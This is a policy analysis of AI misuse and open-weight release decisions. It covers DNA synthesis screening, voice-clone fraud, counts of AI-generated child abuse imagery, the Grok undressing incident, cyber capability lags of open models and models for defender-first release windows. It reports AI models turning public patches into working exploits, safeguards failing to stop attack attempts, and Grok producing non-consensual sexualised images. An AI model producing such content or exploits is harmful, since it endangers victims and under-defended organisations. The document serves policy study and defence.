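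Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January, S. 3741, that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Cotton's office lists three large companies in the industry, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, among the bill's supporters. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking for such a law. People who disagree about open weights can therefore agree on mandatory screening. But by mid-November neither S. 3741 nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed.

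An American law would not bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks requirements for selling in the United States might spread screening abroad without a treaty, because suppliers want access to the American market.

### What screening still misses

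Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without going through a supplier. The November policy requires machines bought with federal money to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Yet Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, could not find anyone who worked full-time on securing these machines. They also report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because methods of assembling DNA from short pieces have improved.

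Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous order. An attacker who knew which suppliers to avoid would evade screening much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information private. A system with these gaps could deter or catch many people, but it would fall well short of the near-perfect record that defence against a pandemic might require.

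Screening also doesn't stop people from using pathogens they already have. Anthropic thought that the avian influenza researcher's group probably had physical access to virus samples, and a scientist with such access may not need to order anything suspicious. Monrad and colleagues are therefore starting work on other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories and live pathogens. They remain optimistic about screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if new technology made it much less effective.

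## Fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery

Fraud and sexual fakes are diffuse misuse, so even a defence that is far from perfect can be worth having. Many of the tools already exist. For example, banks can delay payments and websites can delete images. But the party best placed to use these tools is often not the one that suffers the loss.

### From a recording to a payment

Suppose a student called Daniel has posted a video of himself talking. A fraudster copies his voice with an AI model and telephones Daniel's grandmother. She hears what sounds like Daniel, very upset, saying that he has caused a car accident and needs £4,000 for a lawyer today. The fraudster moves the conversation to a messaging app and sends her bank account details, and she transfers the money herself. The account belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account for a fee, and the money leaves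 it within minutes. That evening she rings Daniel, learns that he is fine, and calls the police.

The fraud exploits trust in a familiar voice, as did the 2019 call in which the caller imitated a chief executive. Several parties could have interrupted the fraud, but each saw only part of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the voice model | The recording and the script if the fraudster uses its service; nothing if he runs a downloaded model | Ask for proof that the speaker consented; close the account |
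| Phone network | The number and the pattern of calls, but not normally the words | Block faked numbers and suspicious callers |
| Messaging service | The age and behaviour of the account, but not the messages if they are encrypted | Warn the recipient; ban the account |
| Grandmother's bank | An unusual payment to somebody new | Delay it, ask questions or refuse |
| Mule's bank | Money arriving and leaving at once | Freeze the account |
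| Police | A report, after the money has gone | Trace the money; prosecute anyone within reach |
| Grandmother | The voice and the story | Hang up and ring Daniel |

What phone companies and banks know would be much more useful if they combined it. A call from a number that came into use that morning is only slightly suspicious, and so is a large payment to a new account. A bank that knew about both would have a good reason to hold the payment. But the phone company has no direct interest in telling the bank, and both have to protect their customers' privacy.

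The grandmother's best defence is to ring Daniel on his usual number, which works no matter how good the imitation is. But she has to think of doing so while she is frightened and somebody is telling her to hurry.

### Who pays for prevention

Suppose delaying suspicious transfers would cost a bank £3 million a year in staff and annoyed customers, and would save its customers £10 million in fraud losses. The delay is worth it overall. But if customers bear all the losses, the bank spends £3 million and gets back only some goodwill. If the law makes the bank bear half the losses, the delay saves it £5 million and is worth paying for.

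Like the bank with no liability, the phone company loses nothing when a call leads to a theft. It may block some calls to keep its customers happy, but it gets complaints when it blocks an honest caller. A messaging service has similar reasons for restraint. The developer of the voice model may never hear about the grandmother. Police forces do not bear the loss either, and they have other cases they are more likely to solve than a £4,000 theft by somebody abroad.

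The grandmother has the strongest incentive to stop the fraud but the least information. This is worse than the free riding in Varian's model, where each defender benefits from its own effort, because most of the parties with useful tools gain little from using them.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent on the previous year. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of this, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). IC3's report had a separate section on AI for the first time. The trade publication PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

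The AI-linked share of losses varies by type of fraud. The table compares IC3's published totals with the AI-linked losses in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | AI-linked share |
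|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7 per cent |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1 per cent |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2 per cent |

"Distress scams" with cloned voices, like the call to Daniel's grandmother, accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1 per cent of total AI-linked losses. Investment fraud accounted for about 70 per cent. AARP (2026), an American organisation for people over 50, puts the AI-linked losses of people aged 60 and above at $352 million.

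The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. That is a reasonable floor for losses to fraud in which criminals used AI, because victims often cannot tell that software wrote a message or produced a voice. But it is not a floor for the losses that AI caused, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a scam written by a person.

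The figures also cannot show a trend yet, because 2025 is the first year with a separate AI section. If the number rises next year, part of the increase may come from victims having learned to mention AI in their complaints.

### Counting AI-generated abuse imagery

Statistics on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery have misled many people. American companies must report suspected abuse imagery to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is about 22 times the 2024 figure, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on.

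In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn traced much of the confusion to the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. Companies ticked it for AI-made images, for users' requests to a chatbot, and for old abuse images found in data meant for training a model. All of Amazon's reports were of the last kind. Amazon compared its training data with digital fingerprints of known images, and said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It also set its scanner to report doubtful matches, so many of its reports may have been false alarms.

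Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated imagery, so at least 78 per cent of the total did not. For about six months, newspapers and politicians treated the total as evidence of a very large volume of AI-generated imagery. Amazon could have explained its reports much sooner. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of the CyberTipline said the company had provided almost no information about where the material came from.

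Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, or roughly 2 per cent of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received. Pfefferkorn concluded from the early figures that reports of AI-generated material were very few. NCMEC's later breakdown makes this look somewhat too optimistic:

- More than 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.
- More than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request.
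- More than 145,000 concerned people using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a written request.
- More than 133,000 did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

The first group makes up only about 0.03 per cent of all reports. Adding the second and third raises the share to nearly 1 per cent, but this includes attempts that may have failed. Companies also label AI-generated material poorly. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000.

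The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down, counts differently because its analysts look at the material themselves. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports with realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the IWF's total of confirmed reports of all kinds as 312,030, so about 0.16 per cent contained realistic AI imagery. A report can contain one image or thousands, and these 491 contained 8,029 images and videos.

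Videos account for the most alarming increase, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Still images seem to have fallen over the same period, from about 7,000 to about 4,600, judging by the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. But according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), the IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. That is a serious increase, though it would look less dramatic if measured against 2024. The IWF cautions that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, which must also be true of stills.

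A small share can still involve severe harm. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. New images also weaken an important centralised defence, fingerprint matching. Once a database holds an image's fingerprint, every platform using it can block copies automatically, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on record.

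### Downloaded models and hosted services

The IWF's analysts also read offenders' forums, which provide better evidence on open models than the totals do. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for people who generate abuse imagery. Offenders run the models on their own machines, where nobody refuses or records their requests. They also share small add-on files that adapt a model to produce a particular kind of image or the likeness of a particular child. Analysts counted 202 adapted models on one forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims of abuse.

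Some of these forums warn members not to use hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and ban people who try, for fear that a service could identify them. This is good evidence that monitoring deters committed offenders from using hosted services, but much weaker evidence that it prevents abuse, because the same people can use a downloaded model.

The IWF also thinks the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. The timing is consistent with this, and its analysts saw offenders take up the new models immediately. But the IWF does not record which model produced each video, so it does not know how many of the 3,443 videos were made with open models.

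No official figure divides all AI-generated abuse between open models and hosted services. NCMEC's reports come largely from companies that can see what their users do, so they include almost no private use. OpenAI filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, which may reflect good detection rather than models that are unusually easy to abuse. The IWF sees forums and websites but not offline machines or encrypted exchanges.

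Many people who make sexual fakes are schoolboys and other ordinary users who want a result from one photograph in a few seconds, rather than committed offenders with powerful computers. "Nudify" apps and websites, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, serve these users. The operator of a nudify site could stop the abuse but makes money from it. Open models make such a site easier to build because its owner does not need a model developer's permission.

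### Grok and a defender who could have acted

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs those people had posted. Grok answered in public, beneath the original posts. One of the fakes showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini.

This was close to an ideal case for a single defender, because the same group of companies ran the model, received every request and operated the social network where many of the pictures spread.

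The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear, so many of the images may have been legal. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes millions of sexually explicit images made without consent, which is more than the estimate can support. Even a tenth of the estimate, about 300,000 images, would be a very large number for a company that could have blocked the requests.

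In January 2026 X first limited Grok's image tool in replies to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. X could have restricted the tool from the beginning, so its choices explain the delay better than a lack of technology does. Much the same is true of Meta's scam advertising.

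The case is therefore evidence against relying on a single defender's goodwill, but it also shows why having a single defender helps. Governments and users knew which company to pressure, and that company could impose limits on everybody, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

### Making payment firms share the loss

The United Kingdom has tried to correct banks' incentives. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a transfer. The firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. It can also deduct up to £100.

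Under this rule, Daniel's grandmother would probably get back all or nearly all of her £4,000. The rule also gives the mule's bank a financial reason to watch for accounts that pass money straight on. The bank had little such reason when the victim bore the loss.

Splitting the cost of fraud can weaken a bank's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a check by the sending bank would cost £6 million and prevent £10 million of fraud. The check is worth having, but a bank that bears half the losses would save only £5 million and might not buy it. The phone network, the messaging service and the developer of the voice model still pay nothing.

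The evidence so far is much better on compensation than on prevention. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 88 per cent of the money covered by the rule in its first nine months. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, found that cases of authorised fraud fell by about 8 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while losses rose by about 12 per cent. Losses might have risen further without the rule, but we can't tell from these figures. The fall in cases is some evidence against the worry that people would become careless once they expected a refund.

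The rule covers transfers between accounts in the United Kingdom. A fraudster can ask for cash or persuade the victim to pay an account abroad. Some frauds will probably move to these routes as domestic transfers become harder to exploit.

### Removing images and banning tools

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements. NCMEC runs a separate service, also called Take It Down, that platforms join voluntarily.

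The Act makes each platform responsible for the copies it hosts, which is a clear improvement for victims whose requests companies used to ignore. But somebody first has to find the image and ask for its removal. A fake could spread through a whole school before the victim knows it exists, and the platform would then have two days from the request to remove it. There is no good public measure yet of whether the duty has reduced the number of people who make or see these images. Counting removals would not answer that, because removals rise with abuse as well as with compliance.

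From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers general-purpose services as well as nudify apps, since it also applies to providers that fail to build in adequate safeguards. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible, argued that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

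The ban would have given xAI a strong financial reason to act before the Grok pictures spread. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make large companies think harder about protection. It will probably have less effect on small operators outside the EU with no European office or assets.

Early enforcement was patchy. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires. One day is too soon to judge the law, but countries without a regulator are unlikely to pursue many sites.

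The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. This may prove to be the most useful part of the policy. A regulator may never find the person behind a website, but an app store can remove an app for all its users, and a search engine can make a site much harder to find. Each of these companies can do part of what a single defender would do, even when the developer will not.

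### Private copies and early harm

None of these duties gives anyone control over a model already on somebody's computer. The EU can punish a company that offers an undressing service, but the AI Act's duties on users generally don't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law still applies, but the police can act only once they learn of the offence.

Britain has gone further than most countries by making it illegal to adapt a model to produce child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model. Anyone who makes one faces up to five years in prison. The police can therefore act against suppliers, who are easier to find than people who use the models at home. American law is less settled. The IWF notes a district court ruling that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse imagery, though not its production.

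Reimbursement can undo much of the harm of a fraud because money is replaceable, although it does not help a victim who is too ashamed to report the fraud. A platform's duty to remove a fake sexual image begins only after somebody has made it, and removal cannot undo the harm to the same extent. Classmates may already have seen or saved the image, and an extortionist can use it without posting it. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of these fakes involved AI.

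## Whether withholding weights gives defenders time

People who want to withhold a model's weights generally hope to delay attackers long enough for hospitals, banks and health ministries to prepare. Few expect to keep the model's capabilities from attackers for good. Whether the delay helps depends on how long it lasts, which attackers it affects, and what defenders can finish in the meantime.

### The measured lag

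The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. It compared models using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of re-estimates of the two models' scores, which is generous to open models. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

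The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the index leaves out.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2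 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but closer overall to a model from December 2025.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this is weak evidence that the gap has widened again. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI tested only cyber skills, so its figures don't show how long a health ministry has before an open model matches the best closed ones in biology.

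### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, immediately offered it through its own service, and published the weights 11 days later. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best Western models on popular tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model's arrival prompted the technology industry's July letter defending open weights.

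K3 was further behind at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

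Yet K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The length of K3's lag therefore seems to depend on the task. A criminal looking for badly defended clinics would care more about the network attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

Fewer people can run K3 than can download it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips working together. A well-funded criminal group could perhaps rent that much hardware, but a clinic probably could not.

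If Moonshot had never published K3's weights, attackers would have waited about four weeks for a model at least as good. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and Epoch AI later ranked that model first among open models on cyber tasks. Open models lag several months behind the best closed models because the developers of those closed models all keep their weights private. If a single developer of open models withholds its weights, attackers usually have to wait only until the next developer publishes.

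Moonshot tried a different kind of restraint with its next model, K3.1 Pro. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the earlier K3. Nobody has checked these figures independently, but if they are roughly right, the cuts undid only a small part of three months' progress.

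### How long defences take

The table compares a lag of four to seven months with the time some defences need. The entries for software and banks are rough judgements, and the others are based on the dates of actual laws, policies and vaccines.

| Defence | Time needed | Fits within the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a website | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Updating hospital equipment | Months, or never if the maker has stopped supporting it | Often not |
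| Adding a bank check on suspicious payments | Months once the bank decides to act; longer if it waits for a law | Sometimes |
| Making American platforms remove fake sexual images | One year from the law's passage to the removal duty | No |
| Starting the new American rules on DNA screening | 11 months from announcement to full effect | No |
| Authorising a new vaccine | Just under 11 months for Covid-19, with delivery taking longer | No |

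Withholding weights gives enough time mainly to defenders who control the system under attack, and they need the help least. Much of the time to prepare for fraud has already passed, because criminals can now clone voices and write convincing messages. Withholding a new model's weights therefore does little to protect potential victims.

A steady lag also doesn't accumulate across models. If open models always trail by six months, each dangerous capability reaches the public six months later than it otherwise would. A country that needs two years to build a vaccine factory gets six extra months in total, however many models developers withhold.

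### Who has to wait

Commey's paper presents a mathematical model of withholding weights that includes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Scattered defenders also look for substitutes, but often can't use those options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and easy to get.

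Commey assumes that when a developer withholds a model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group obtains one at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. Commey says these rates are illustrative assumptions.

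The chance that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Publication gives everyone the model at once, so it raises each group's chance of having the model or a substitute to 1, an increase of e^(−λ*t*). At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers would have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute after one year, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. Publication therefore adds 39 percentage points for those attackers and 50 for defenders.

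Withholding thus gives a relative advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster, which in the baseline case is the sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers may find substitutes at a rate close to zero, in which case they gain almost the full 100 points from publication, more than anyone else. Publication could therefore leave a hospital worse off even though it gives the hospital the same model as a foreign intelligence agency, because thousands of petty criminals would have it too.

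Publication can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 82 points for attackers after a year and only 22 for defenders. This might happen if several companies sold similar closed models to hospitals and banks but checked their customers carefully. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, publication can help them more if each attacker gets much more use out of the model than a defender does.

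Commey treats the two groups' waits as independent and acknowledges that this rules out events that affect both at once. This is a serious limitation, because the release of a rival open model can affect both. GLM-5.3, for example, reached criminals and hospitals on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups wait about equally long and differ mainly in hardware, skill and ability to steal models. The claim that withholding favours sophisticated attackers is then strongest for states that can steal a model or build their own.

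### The race to finish first

A defender-first window protects people only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which chosen defenders finish, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. In Commey's model the chance of success is

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

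The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), the attackers need three months on average to find a substitute (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). The defenders' chance of success is about 0.111 × 0.989, or 0.11. An unlimited window would raise it only to 1/9, because the attackers will usually have found a substitute long before the defenders are ready. Helping the defenders finish in six months on average would raise it to about 0.33 with the same one-year window.

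The next table uses the same formula with Commey's slower baseline rate for attackers, 0.95.

| Defenders' average time to finish | Two-week window | Four-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 36 per cent | 91 per cent | 93 per cent |
| About five months | 9 per cent | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Two years | 2 per cent | 13 per cent | 26 per cent |

A four-month window is nearly as good as a year for a software company that can finish in a month, but almost useless for a defence that takes two years. The figures for two weeks are probably too high, because the formula includes some chance of finishing on the first day, and even an easy patch needs testing. The formula also describes one typical defender. When thousands of hospitals have to install a fix, the slowest will finish much later than that.

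### Comparing four release policies

Commey then compares four policies by the total benefits of access minus the expected harm. *Controlled access* keeps the weights private. A *defender-first window* ends in public release. *Safeguarded open release* publishes the weights immediately with the model's refusals in place, and *unrestricted release* publishes them with minimal restrictions.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions, such as how fast each side moves, how much harm opportunistic misuse does and how much society gains from open models. Safeguarded open release came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and unrestricted release in 6.8 per cent.

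These percentages are shares of the points in a range that Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they change with the range. Controlled access won at 7.7 per cent of points with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones, where safeguarded open release won at 33.4 per cent. In the main comparison, controlled access won at only 2.5 per cent of the points where opportunistic misuse did the least harm, but at 38.2 per cent of those where it did the most. Someone who fears engineered disease and someone who worries about spam could therefore use the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

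The good result for safeguarded release also depends on safeguards that a skilled attacker can remove. In the main comparison, Commey assumes they still deter between 30 and 85 per cent of opportunistic misuse, because casual users will not bother to remove them. This may be too optimistic, because casual users can download copies with the refusals already removed, like those CBS News found on Hugging Face.

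Better data could settle some of this. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time each side needs to get a substitute, the time from getting an AI model to having working protection, and the number of attackers who could act only after a public release. Until someone measures them, the model is more useful for checking an argument about delay than for choosing a policy.

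### Early access in 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most prominent attempt to give defenders a head start. Its initial partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 organisations were to get Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Willison accepted the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare.

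The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. In Commey's terms, the partners had the model, and μ was now the obstacle. Anthropic later said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patched software.

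Clinics and small utilities outside the programme benefit when their suppliers are in it, though they still have to install the patches. Anthropic offers a separate product, Claude Security, which lets other organisations check their own code with its public models. That will help a small software firm more than a clinic, which writes little code.

Patches can endanger organisations that are slow to install them. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox is comparatively easy to update. If a fix to hospital software is just as useful to attackers, they may have months to exploit it, so a programme that produces thousands of patches could leave the slowest organisations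 worse off for a while.

The head start seems to have lasted several months. If Epoch AI's October estimate counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared in April. Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro suggest that open models may since have narrowed the gap considerably, although the company says its model still trails the best closed ones.

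Developers of open models can also give defenders access first, though for a much shorter time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the core of the Linux operating system, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It published the weights after 11 days, three days early. Eleven days is enough time to repair a website, but very few hospitals could have installed a new fix by then.

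OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article cites the tests of Kimi K3 to suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat. Those tests are only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking and later produced the Firefox attacks.

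### Using the interval to adapt

Delay helps little if defenders don't use it. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as more developers learn to build it. They want societies to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the case of Daniel's grandmother, a voice service could avoid the fraud by requiring the speaker's consent, a bank could defend against it by delaying the payment, and a refund would remedy the loss.

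In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks using this time well is more realistic than trying to stop the spread altogether. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare.

Early warning is a better reason to delay releasing weights than the hope of keeping a capability secret. When a closed model gains a new ability, hospitals can learn roughly what criminals may be able to download in half a year. But a defence that takes 11 months has to begin four to seven months before that warning arrives, so governments would have to pay for air filters, vaccine factories and hospital technicians based on forecasts.

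People also disagree about whether defenders can adapt fast enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue is right where one party can apply a central fix, but Papadatos's objection is stronger where every hospital has to make the change itself.

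Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, doubts that societies will prepare at all. He argues that people hate spending money to prevent a disaster but are eager to react, or overreact, after the first harm. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models before governments panic and ban them. He finds this tolerable for hacking because the early attacks would be survivable. He expects early attacks to serve as a similar warning in biology, where AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly.

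He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack in between. A ban after the first serious attack also could not recall the models people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning is therefore much riskier for catastrophic misuse than for fraud.

Commey proposes tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise install the patches. This would stop a developer from treating a two-week delay as protection in itself. But if the milestone is that every hospital has installed the fix, the developer may wait for years, and another developer may publish a comparable model first.

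## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

A developer that waits for every hospital to install every fix may never release any weights, so it has to decide which threats justify withholding them. The differences between fraud, hacking and disease suggest five questions. What does the model add to what attackers already have? Who could defend against its misuse? Can they act before the harm occurs? Could society survive a first failure? What do defenders lose if the weights stay private?

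### What a model adds

The usual way to answer the first question comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. Suppose fraudsters with existing voice models fool 10 of every 1,000 people they call, and a new model would let them fool 11. Its marginal risk is one extra victim per 1,000 calls, even if the fraudsters use it to fool all 11.

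*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then presents evidence that publishing the weights would make the threat worse, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

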